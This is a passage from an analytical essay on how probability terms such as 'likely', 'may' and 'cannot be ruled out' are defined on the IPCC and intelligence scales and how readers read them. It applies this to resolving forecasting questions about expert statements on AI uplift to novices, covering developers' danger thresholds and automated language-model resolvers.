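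The structure of each scale also affects what authors can honestly write when they are unsure of the probability itself. The IPCC asks authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so "likely" suggests that they could not support "very likely", but it does not commit them to a figure below 90%. If they think the chance is somewhere between 70% and 97%, "likely" covers the whole range. In ICD 203 that range spans three bands, and an American analyst would have to choose one. An IPCC panel could later move from "likely" to "very likely" because better evidence had ruled out the lower figures, even if its best guess had hardly changed.

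Some disagreements are too wide to fit within one term's range, even when the bands are nested. The members of Kent's board gave odds from 20% to 80% for the same sentence about Yugoslavia, and no term on any of the three scales covers that range.

A question can also ask about the opposite event, such as whether body X will call it unlikely that AI provides meaningful uplift. On the American scale, if uplift is "likely" (55–80%), its absence has a chance of 20–45%, which is exactly the band for "unlikely". The IPCC's terms are also symmetric, so if one outcome is likely, the alternatives are unlikely. On the British scale, however, if uplift is "likely" (55–75%), its absence has a chance of 25–45%, which could be either "unlikely" or a "realistic possibility". A resolver should therefore not infer a term for the opposite event from a British judgment.

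Authors sometimes use no scale term because they are sure of a finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow them to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. In 2007 the IPCC called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal". A resolver who searched that sentence for "likely" would find nothing, although it makes a stronger claim than "virtually certain".

### What confidence measures

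A confidence level is meant to show how well supported a probability is, since an estimate of 60% can come from a thousand careful observations or from a guess.

Before assigning confidence, IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement across the scientific community, not just among themselves, as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid with nine cells. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and generally rises as evidence and agreement increase. The grid does not fix the confidence level for each cell, so two teams could assign different levels to the same cell. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without a confidence level.

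Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so "high confidence", for example, does not mean 80%. The warning was needed because the IPCC used to define its confidence levels with numbers. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the guidance for the fifth assessment removed the numerical definitions that authors had for the fourth, published in 2007. An independent review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, had recommended in 2010 that authors stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. A resolver therefore has to check the date of an IPCC report before deciding what "high confidence" means in it.

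British intelligence analysts rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low. They base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from. The UK government says the rating can also indicate how easily the judgment might change, particularly if it concerns the future.

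American analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, but their agencies have not agreed on what the levels measure. According to a National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024), with information up to April 2019, every agency put most weight on the quality of sources. Some agencies also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving them. The paper adds that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products, which would make the rating much less informative.

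### When the IPCC gives no probability

The likelihood scale is optional for IPCC authors. Mastrandrea and colleagues give six criteria, lettered A to F, for choosing the form of a finding based on how much the IPCC authors know.

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| A. The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only, with no confidence level |
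| B. They know whether it is positive or negative, but little about its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C. They know its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| D. They can give a range | The likelihood or probability of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E. They can give a probability for an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood, normally with high or very high confidence |
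| F. They can give a full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, normally with high or very high confidence |

Authors who can meet only criterion A, B or C should not use a likelihood term. This rule could easily decide how a question about AI uplift resolves. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, found an 85.5% probability that AI assistance gave novices some benefit, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain. An IPCC-style panel that accepted this probability could apply criterion E and call some benefit "likely". But criterion E normally requires high confidence, and the panel would be relying on one trial and an analysis that the researchers added afterwards. A more cautious panel might choose criterion B and write, without using the word "likely", that AI assistance helps novices, with low confidence.

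Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid IPCC authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The term means that the probability lies between 33% and 66%, which rules out both a 5% chance and a 95% chance. Authors who cannot rule those out should describe the evidence and agreement instead. ICD 203 has no equivalent rule for "roughly even chance", although it requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty. A resolver can therefore read the IPCC's term as a real judgment of the odds, but should check the surrounding text before reading the American term the same way.

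This matters most for questions that settle at a value between 0 and 1. A resolver who settles at 50% because the IPCC wrote "limited evidence, low agreement" has supplied a probability that the IPCC chose not to give.

### Putting likelihood and confidence together

ICD 203 bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may not write "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely". She has to say that an attack is likely, and explain in another sentence how good the basis for that judgment is. The ban followed complaints from senior readers who could not tell what the combined statements meant. According to the paper ODNI released, a senior official told analysts writing the President's Daily Brief and the intelligence council's papers in 2013 to separate the two, and the 2015 directive made this a general rule. Confusion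 continued, according to the same paper, partly because the same considerations, such as the quality of the sources, affect both the probability and the confidence.

The paper illustrates the connection between likelihood and confidence with an imaginary war. It accepts "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" followed by a statement of moderate confidence, but treats "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" followed by a statement of low confidence as nonsense.

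There is a mathematical argument for this if low confidence means that the judgment could easily change. If an analyst's probabilities are consistent, the figure she gives today equals the average of the figures she expects to give after seeing more evidence. Suppose she says 97% today, and let *q* be the chance that new evidence will bring her down to 50% or lower. In those cases her doubt would be at least 50%, so her average future doubt is at least 0.5 × *q*. That average must equal her doubt today, which is 3%, so *q* is at most 0.03 ÷ 0.5, or 6%. If she says 60% today, the same calculation allows *q* to be as high as 80%. An analyst who thinks her judgment could easily change can therefore call it "likely", but not "almost certain".

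The argument is weaker if confidence refers only to the sources. An analyst with poor sources on Sylvania's plans could then have low confidence but still be almost certain that it will not invade tomorrow, because countries rarely invade each other on any given day. A reader would need to know which meaning the analyst intended, and American agencies have not settled on one.

The IPCC allows a sentence to state both likelihood and confidence. Under its guidance, a likelihood term normally requires high or very high confidence, which the sentence then need not mention. If confidence is lower, the sentence should say so. A finding that the IPCC calls "likely" without a confidence level therefore implies at least high confidence, but the same wording in a US intelligence paper does not.

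Mach and colleagues (2017) studied the terms used across the IPCC's fifth assessment and found that author teams related confidence to likelihood in different ways, often without making clear which approach they had taken. Some teams chose a wider likelihood range so that they could claim more confidence in it. Others did not, so the same pair of words could reflect different reasoning in different chapters.

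The fifth assessment's findings on climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, show the problem. The assessment states with high confidence that sensitivity is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and with only medium confidence that it is very unlikely to be above 6°C. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance, so the first finding implies at most about a one-third chance that sensitivity is above 6°C. Because this follows from a high-confidence finding, it should have high confidence too. The assessment then seems to express both high and medium confidence about sensitivity above 6°C.

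A proposal published in 2018 resolves this by attaching confidence to the probability statement rather than the outcome. Authors can then have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most 33%. The second claim is weaker, so the same evidence supports it better. Similarly, people might say that a friend will probably arrive by eight and will definitely arrive by ten.

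The formal version gives each confidence level its own set of probability distributions. The set for high confidence contains everything in the set for medium confidence, and usually more. An event's range at a given level runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in that level's set assigns to it. The range at high confidence is therefore at least as wide as the range at medium confidence. A group of findings is consistent if some arrangement of nested sets fits all of them, so writers can check the statements in a long report against each other.

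Mach and colleagues preferred that future reports normally state only the likelihood. This would make findings easier to read but would leave out how much evidence supports them. For example, in 2013 the IPCC gave the same likely range for climate sensitivity as it had in 1990, after more than two decades of further research. A report that gave only the likelihood would have shown no change, but it seems useful for people who base decisions on the report to know that the further research supported the same range.

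### What "likely, low confidence" asserts

Suppose body X follows the IPCC's scale and writes, "AI assistance is likely to provide novices with meaningful uplift (low confidence)." This means that body X puts the probability of meaningful uplift at 66% or more, but that the evidence for this is weak or experts disagree about it. Such statements should be rare, because under the guidance authors should preferably have high confidence in a finding before using any likelihood term. They should also present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them.

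Low confidence does not put the stated probability below 66%. Reducing "likely" to something nearer even odds would be a mistake, because the panel has already considered the weak evidence and could have used its term for a roughly even chance if it had meant that. Multiplying the probability by the confidence would also be a mistake, since confidence has no number. Kent rejected similar arithmetic for "we believe it likely".

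New studies could raise a low-confidence probability to 95% or lower it to 20%, so low confidence doesn't mean that the probability will fall. Under the 2018 proposal, a panel could help its readers by adding a weaker claim that it can support better, such as "more likely than not (high confidence)". The two statements are compatible because every probability from 66% to 100% is above 50%.

A question that depends only on whether body X will call meaningful uplift "likely" should resolve Yes on this sentence. A question writer who wants to exclude judgments based on weak evidence also has to set a minimum confidence level in the resolution criteria. The criteria should also require the resolver to look beyond a single sentence, because authors who follow ICD 203 state the confidence level in a different sentence.

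Suppose that body X leaves out the likelihood term and writes, "AI assistance provides novices with meaningful uplift (medium confidence)." This is a normal form for an IPCC finding. Body X has stated that uplift occurs and rated the support for that statement, but has given no probability. If a question requires the words "likely or stronger", its criteria don't cover this case. The resolver cannot treat medium confidence as a 50% probability, or the sentence as an unqualified statement of fact.

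## How readers interpret probability words

A published scale defines what a report's authors should mean by "likely", but it helps readers only if they know and follow it. Experiments since 2009 have found that many do not, even when they can open the official table with one click.

### Readers with and without the official table

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 people at the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability its authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time. The remaining participants saw a numerical range printed beside each probability term,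 either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one inside it.

When the text contained no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range for the term. Printed numbers reduced this to 41%. Participants' misreadings tended to be towards the middle of the scale. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but a quarter of participants took it to mean less than 70%. Without printed numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With printed numbers, the medians were 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely", and the latter was still well above the IPCC's limit of 10% for that term.

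The table behind the button helped only a little. Across the four main terms, 6% of people's ranges fell entirely within the official range when they had no guidance, compared with 13.5% when they could open the table.

Larger studies found the same pattern. The table below gives the average share of best estimates that fell inside the official band.

| Study | Scale | No guidance | Table available | Numbers beside the term |
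|---|---|---|---|---|
| National US survey by Budescu's group, 2012 | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Survey in 24 countries by Budescu's group, 2014 | IPCC | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | ICD 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The 2014 survey collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) told the IPCC that readers in every sample placed its terms closer to 50% than its authors intended. Printed numbers improved readers' interpretations, especially of the most extreme terms, for which they doubled the rate of correct readings, according to Carnegie Mellon University, home of one of the researchers. The numbers also brought readings in different languages closer together. People who had only a link to the table clicked on it about one time in eight.

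The American intelligence scale did better. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. People either saw the ICD 203 band in brackets after the term, had a link to the full table, saw the band when they moved the mouse over the term, or had no guidance. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official band by dividing the width of the shared part by the distance from the lowest to the highest value in either range. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official band is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53%.

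Average overlap was 32% without guidance, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with the brackets. Fewer than half of the people with the link ever opened the table. Those who did opened it for about two in every eight statements, and their overlap was still only 44%.

Differences between the scales may explain these figures, so they don't establish that American intelligence writes more clearly than climate scientists do. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the IPCC's nested ranges confuse readers, who may not realise that "likely" extends to 100%. The ICD 203 bands are also closer to the probabilities people already assign to the words. For example, a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% is within the ICD 203 band, which starts at 80%, but outside the IPCC's. The participants may also have been unusually careful, since they came from a pool of people who had asked to hear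 more about a research project. More numerate participants followed the bands more closely.

In the 2014 survey, 60% of estimates fell outside the band even though it was printed in the sentence. Part of the reason seems to be that participants had to say what the authors meant, and their own opinions affected their answers. In the 2012 survey, readings varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between politics and best estimates for their intelligence statements, but they asked only whether people were liberal or conservative, not what they thought about foreign policy.

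A resolver has an easier task than these participants if the resolution criteria depend on which term the report uses, because the resolver can find the term and look up its band. If the criteria depend on what body X "believes" or "considers", the resolver has to estimate what the authors meant, which people in these experiments did badly. Forecasters need the numbers as much as the resolver does, and probably only some of them will open a link to ICD 203 at the bottom of a question. The term should therefore appear as "likely (55–80%)" throughout the question.

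Printing probability bands beside words like "likely" does not clarify a vaguely described event. Budescu and colleagues noticed that participants gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold days than in one about a sea-level rise of four metres. They suspected that the vagueness of "most extreme" affected how people read "likely", though the two events also differ in other ways. "Meaningful uplift" is at least as vague, so it could affect how forecasters read "likely" in the same way.

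### Scales built from people's own usage

If readers do not follow the official probability bands, the bands could be redrawn to match how readers interpret the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tried two methods of doing this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. The simpler method plots the distribution of readers' best estimates for each term and puts the boundary between neighbouring terms where their curves cross.

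The other method uses what psychologists call a membership function, which describes how well each probability fits a word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a participant says that "likely" means between 60% and 90%, and most typically 75%. The function is 0 at 60%, rises in a straight line to 1 at 75%, and falls back to 0 at 90%. Its value at 65% is 1/3, because 65% is a third of the way from 60% to 75%. The researchers averaged these functions over all participants and assigned each probability to the term that fitted it best.

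They built their climate scale from the answers of about 350 Americans and tested it on British and Australian participants from the 2014 survey.

| Term | IPCC | Scale from membership functions |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

About a quarter of the British and Australian estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges, although these participants could consult the IPCC's table. Between 40% and 50% fell inside the new ranges, depending on the method and the country. (The article's text and its table of results give slightly different figures.)

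This is a real improvement, but some of it comes from making the extreme bands wider, and a wider band matches more readers' interpretations while telling them less. The new scale also has only four terms for the full range of probabilities and none for the middle, which is why its "likely" begins at 40%. That is too low for resolving forecasting questions, because a question could resolve Yes on something a panel called "likely" but gave only a 40% chance.

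Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, fitted eight terms. They built scales from these ratings and compared them with the answers of 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British answers matched the scale based on membership functions, 53% matched the official American scale and 56% matched the scale Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time, which had different bands from today's yardstick. For most terms, the British analysts' answers matched the American scale better than their own. For example, their average figure for "probably" was 79%, but their own organisation's band stopped at 70%.

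The American scale's poor average depends heavily on its two extreme terms. According to the supplement by Ho and colleagues, none of the British answers for "remote chance" fell inside the American band of 1–5%, and only 12% of those for "almost certain" fell inside 95–99%. Neither band contains a multiple of ten. If the British analysts used the same form as the Canadians, which listed only multiples of ten, an answer could fall inside these bands only when an analyst rated two figures equally, such as 90% and 100%, and the researchers averaged them. When the researchers left out the extreme terms, the American scale matched 81% of the answers and the scale from membership functions matched 79%. The experiment gives little reason to think that analysts misunderstand the middle of the American scale, and with 27 people it could not have detected a small difference.

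A scale built from usage shows how people in general read a probability word. It cannot replace bands that body X has published, because the resolver needs to know what body X meant by the word.

### Words for possibility

None of these experiments tested "may" or "cannot be ruled out", because the official scales do not include them. The little evidence on such words suggests that people agree least about what they mean. In Wark's survey, analysts agreed far less about "possibly" than about "probably".

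"Realistic possibility" did even worse, although the British analysts were interpreting a term from their own service's scale. The supplement by Ho and colleagues indicates that at most 4% of the analysts' answers fell inside the official band, which is at most one person among about 25 respondents. One small sample can't show how analysts read the phrase today, after its band changed, but it suggests that publishing a range for a possibility phrase is not enough to make people use that range.

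People may also use "possible" to mean close to the maximum, rather than to express a probability. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova described laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and asked people which duration was "certain" and which was "possible". People chose low values for "certain", and for "possible" they chose high or maximum values that few batteries reach.

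If expert panels write in the same way, "AI assistance may provide meaningful uplift" could describe the top of a range of effects, with most novices gaining little. A resolver who asks only whether "may" means 20% or 50% would then mistake a statement about how large the effect could be for one about how often it occurs.

### Grave outcomes

Readers tend to give the same phrase a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Someone who takes "a slight chance" of rain to mean 1–5% will probably take "a slight chance" of a hurricane to mean closer to 10–15%. If body X wrote that there was "a slight chance" of novices gaining meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon, a resolver might therefore assign the phrase a higher probability than he would in a report on software bugs.

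An event's severity can also affect the writer's choice of words, which may or may not cancel out the reader's adjustment. Budescu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Patt and Schrag, who found that people who choose probability words and people who receive them interpret the words differently, depending on how severe the event is. Patt and Schrag suspected that this would make the public underestimate the IPCC's probabilities, the opposite of what the hurricane example would suggest. A resolver therefore cannot correct for severity by moving every estimate about a catastrophe up or down by a few points.

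Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. In two experiments, people read about hazards with stated probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and judged the same probability to be higher if the hazard could cause a catastrophe. But a resolver deciding whether 30% is above 55% will get the same answer whether the report is about drizzle or an epidemic. Calibrated terms work the same way. "Unlikely" in ICD 203 means 20–45% for every subject, and a resolver should apply that band even if the word feels too mild for a biological attack.

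### Phrases that point towards or away from the event

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. "There is some possibility that the treatment will work" draws attention to success, while "it is quite uncertain whether the treatment will work" draws attention to failure. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment after reading the first kind of phrase as after reading the second, even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

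Body X could likewise write "there is some possibility that AI assistance provides novices with meaningful uplift" or "it is quite uncertain whether AI assistance provides novices with meaningful uplift". A resolver who relies on his overall impression may lean towards Yes for the first and No for the second, even though the panel's estimate could be the same in both cases. To check whether the emphasis swayed him, he can reword the sentence with the opposite emphasis and see whether his answer changes.

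The direction of a phrase also affects how people combine several opinions. When two advisers each say that there is "a chance" of something, listeners form a higher estimate than either adviser conveyed, even if both phrases imply a low probability, and they form a lower one when both advisers say that it is "rather unlikely". This can be reasonable if the advisers have separate evidence. However, if three institutes all write that AI "may" help novices after reading the same laboratory trial, the third statement adds little to the first.

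Negative terms also produce more disagreement than positive ones. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and about 13 points for "likely" and "very likely". The researchers suggest that "likely" makes people think of reasons why the event would happen, whereas "unlikely" refers to the event's absence without describing it. A question writer who can choose should therefore set the threshold at a positive term.

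### The case for words

Budescu and colleagues want numbers beside every term, but they also give good reasons for the IPCC's use of words. Scientists' estimates can differ considerably, and a word lets them agree on a statement when they can't agree on a number. Using a word also signals to readers that no single value sums up the uncertainty. Many organisations worry that a number would look more exact than the evidence justifies. People also find words more natural, and Budescu reports that they overwhelmingly prefer to use them when communicating uncertainty. Another reason to avoid numbers, which Ho and colleagues mention in connection with legal standards of proof, is that they can expose errors of judgment.

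Readers disagree more than the authors do, which weakens the argument from disagreement. A quarter of the Illinois participants took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%, but it is hard to believe that any IPCC author who approved the phrase had such a low probability in mind. A numerical range can express the authors' disagreement without adding the readers'. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges, participants narrowed their own, and the typical width for "very likely" fell from 23 percentage points to 11. Authors can print a wide range when they are unsure and a narrower one, such as "likely (66–85%)", when they are surer.

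Preferences are a weak argument too, because a report can give both the word and the number, and because preferences can change with practice. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit under Alan Barnes put a score out of ten beside its verbal judgments, so that a report might call an offensive war "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes reported that his analysts at first resisted using numbers, especially percentages, which looked calculated, but that they later got used to the scores and paid more attention to their judgments as a result. Barnes may have been generous to his own project, but eight years is long enough to show that an intelligence unit can work this way.

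Numbers can be ambiguous too, since readers may take "70%" to mean exactly 70%, about 70%, at least 70% or at most 70%. This doesn't matter for most questions, but it does if an expert body writes "about 55%" and the question resolves Yes at 55% or more.

### Whether the forecasts are accurate

Numbers also make it possible to check how well analysts estimate probabilities. In the main study, *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes compared the outcomes of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts with the numerical probabilities analysts had assigned to them. Ho and colleagues report that 29.5% of the forecasts had a probability of 0 or 1, implying certainty.

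Mandel and Barnes assessed the calibration and discrimination of Canadian analysts' forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. They discriminate well if events that happen receive higher probabilities than events that don't. The Canadian forecasts did very well on both. Calibration errors came mainly from underconfidence. Analysts gave probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified, particularly for harder forecasts and those that mattered more for policy.

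This is encouraging for anyone who uses such judgments, but it applies to analysts who had to give a number and could later find out whether they were right. An expert panel that writes about AI and biological weapons gets little such feedback, because nobody can run the decisive experiment. A panel might also be more or less cautious than the Canadian analysts.

An expert body's accuracy matters a great deal for a question about whether AI provides uplift, but it is irrelevant to resolving a question about whether that body will write "likely". If a panel were as underconfident as the Canadians, its "likely" would justify a somewhat higher probability than the band indicates.

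### Programs as resolvers

Language models now resolve some forecasting questions without a person. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. If they disagreed, a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cast a deciding vote.

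An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took about 13 minutes each. The system had made four errors. It had resolved one question Yes instead of No, another No instead of Yes, and two that it should have annulled. The researchers started by assuming that every error rate was equally probable, so four errors in 100 give an estimated error rate of (4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

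An error rate of 5% is tolerable for many purposes, but the rate would probably be higher for questions on hedged statements. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which built the system, and the system had already removed most of the difficult cases. Of 14,073 draft questions, it kept only those that other agents had given the top rating for clarity and for being possible to resolve automatically, and then removed duplicates. Most of the remaining questions concerned subjects such as regulatory decisions, court cases and economic figures. The running example should have failed the clarity check because "meaningful uplift" is undefined. The 5% figure therefore does not measure how the two models would treat "may provide". Newer models have since replaced both in the system and may make fewer mistakes.

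Bosse and colleagues report that their agents had trouble extracting specific values from long PDFs and sometimes misinterpreted secondary sources. These weaknesses are particularly awkward for statement questions, because an expert report is usually a long PDF and a news story about it may change "may help novices" to "will help novices". A program that reads only the story would resolve the question on the journalist's wording. The agents also found it hard to establish that something had not happened if nobody would have reported it. To resolve a statement question No, a resolver has to check the whole report for the required sentence, since a search that finds nothing proves little.

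The system also annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, all through the tiebreaker. The three Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none. The human check suggests that about 3.9% of the questions, or around 58, needed annulment, though the interval runs from about 16 to 126. A system like this would probably resolve a question Yes or No based on an ambiguous sentence about uplift when a human administrator might have annulled it.

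Agreement between copies of one model is limited evidence that their answer is correct. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed agent on 100 or more. Copies with the same instructions therefore share some of their mistakes. If they all read "may provide meaningful uplift" as a Yes, they might just tend to interpret such phrases the same way, and a person who wrote or forecast on the question could still reasonably have read it as a No.

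## What "may provide uplift" and "cannot be ruled out" assert

Neither "may" nor "cannot be ruled out" has a published range on the American, British or IPCC scale. A resolver who finds one of them in body X's report therefore has to work out what body X is claiming before applying the criteria. "May" has several ordinary meanings, some of which support a Yes in the running example. "Cannot be ruled out" usually means the evidence doesn't meet some standard for ruling the possibility out, but writers rarely say how high that standard is.

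### Three meanings of "may"

The sentence "AI assistance may provide novices with meaningful uplift" can mean that body X does not know whether such uplift exists and has not excluded it. Kent wanted "possible" to express this bare possibility, with no odds attached. The running example asks whether the report states that AI systems give novices meaningful uplift. On this reading it does not, so the answer is No.

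The sentence can also describe an ability, as "this drill may be used on concrete" does. Kent noted that "could" has this use too, but writers more often use "can" for it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers", because they combine information from the internet and tailor advice to a particular task. That sentence describes what the systems are able to do, so it gives no odds.

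Most resolvers would probably accept "AI systems can provide novices with meaningful uplift" as a Yes. A strict resolver could object that a system doesn't give help if it refuses to answer. This objection has some merit because developers often test for dangerous capabilities on versions of a model without its safeguards, so a statement about ability can be true of the tested model but false of the product the public uses.

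The last meaning is that the effect varies between people. "This medicine may cause drowsiness" means that it makes some patients drowsy. Body X might likewise know that AI helps some novices a great deal and others not at all. Suppose one novice in ten goes from a 2% to a 40% chance of completing a task, and the other nine stay at 2%. The typical novice gains nothing, yet the average chance of success almost triples, from 2% to 5.8%. Someone who reads "novices" as "the typical novice" would not call that meaningful uplift, but someone worried about terrorism would, because an attack needs only one capable person.

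| Meaning of "may" | Rewording | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | It is possible that AI assistance provides novices with meaningful uplift | No |
| Ability | AI systems are able to provide novices with meaningful uplift | Yes, unless the question covers only systems with safeguards |
| Variation | AI assistance provides some novices with meaningful uplift | Yes if "novices" means some of them, No if it means the typical one |

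A resolver can put each rewording into the report's paragraph and see which fits. If the next sentence calls for more research, body X probably meant a bare possibility. If it describes what a model did in a test, "may" is more likely to mean ability. When two rewordings fit equally well, the resolver can't settle the question from the report.

A report can use words like "can" and "could" in different senses. The Australian government's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems "can be used maliciously", which is a claim about ability. It also says that AI "could slow or plateau" between now and 2030, which is only a claim about possibility. This "could" can't imply that a slowdown is more likely than not, because AI progress could also take other paths, and at most one of several incompatible futures can have a probability above 50%.

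A single sentence can also combine different kinds of hedges. A press release about the same report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that companies' tests "could not rule out the possibility that systems could meaningfully help novices" to make biological weapons. "Could not rule out" describes the evidence, and the second "could" describes an ability. "The possibility that" adds nothing. "Meaningfully" describes the size of the effect and would be vague even without the other hedges.

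### How much uplift is "meaningful"

Suppose that body X writes that AI assistance is "likely (55–80%)" to provide meaningful uplift, instead of using "may". Readers know the odds but not what event they apply to, because a likelihood scale doesn't define how large an effect counts as meaningful. As with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the same evidence can make uplift likely or unlikely depending on that threshold.

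Developers' danger thresholds rely on such words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the safety policy in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons. A higher threshold covers models that "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The policy's table of thresholds doesn't quantify either adverb. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, still uses "significantly help".

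OpenAI's corresponding threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition and calls it unclear. The definition does specify a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for Claude Opus 4 was what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. A model will usually seem more helpful against the older baseline, because people in 2021 had fewer good alternatives. Two companies could therefore agree on what a model does but disagree on whether its help is meaningful.

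Paraphrases make this worse because they can change the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) changes the policy's "create/obtain and deploy" to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. A model that helps people obtain a weapon but not deploy it would meet the second wording and arguably not the first. Anthropic later summarised its decision about Opus 4 by saying that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could "uplift" people with basic scientific backgrounds. This summary omits the policy's word "significantly", which makes the bar much lower. A resolver should look up the threshold in the policy itself.

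Adding a probability word does not make a vague size word precise either. After an outside expert tested Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model was "unlikely to uplift experts to a substantially concerning degree". The expert had found some uplift in at least one place, and readers have to guess how much would count as substantially concerning.

### "Cannot be ruled out" and the standard of proof

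Ruling something out means showing, to some standard, that it is not so. Writers who say that something "cannot be ruled out" are saying that they have not met that standard. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether the evidence the writers do have is reassuring.

Suppose that a scan detects 80% of hairline fractures and never shows one that isn't there. Before the scan, one patient had a 5% chance of a fracture and another had a 60% chance. If both scans are clear, the first patient's chance falls to about 1% and the second's to about 23%, and in both cases the radiologist can truthfully write that the scan cannot exclude a fracture. Here the phrase follows evidence that made a fracture less likely. It can also be used when there is no evidence, as when a food-safety panel has no toxicity data on a new ingredient and writes that harm cannot be excluded. And it can follow evidence that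 makes harm more likely, as when an AI model does so well on a test of dangerous skills that its developer can no longer call it safe.

For the same reason, "we found no evidence of meaningful uplift" and "we cannot rule out meaningful uplift" can both be true of the same research, such as a single small, inconclusive study. Readers would probably find the second more alarming, although the two differ only in emphasis.

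Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in evaluations. If a model performs badly enough on a rule-out evaluation, Anthropic concludes that it is below a danger threshold. Passing a rule-in evaluation shows that a model has crossed the threshold, but these evaluations are harder to pass and more expensive to run, often because they involve human participants. If a model does well on a rule-out evaluation but has not passed a rule-in evaluation, it is accurate to say that its having crossed the threshold "cannot be ruled out."

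A test can rule out a dangerous capability only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. In October 2024 the blog Planned Obsolescence applied this standard to OpenAI's claim that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI had cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
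|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 81% | about 79% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 69% (near-final version) | not reported |
| Planning the copying and joining of DNA | 39% (near-final version) | 60% |

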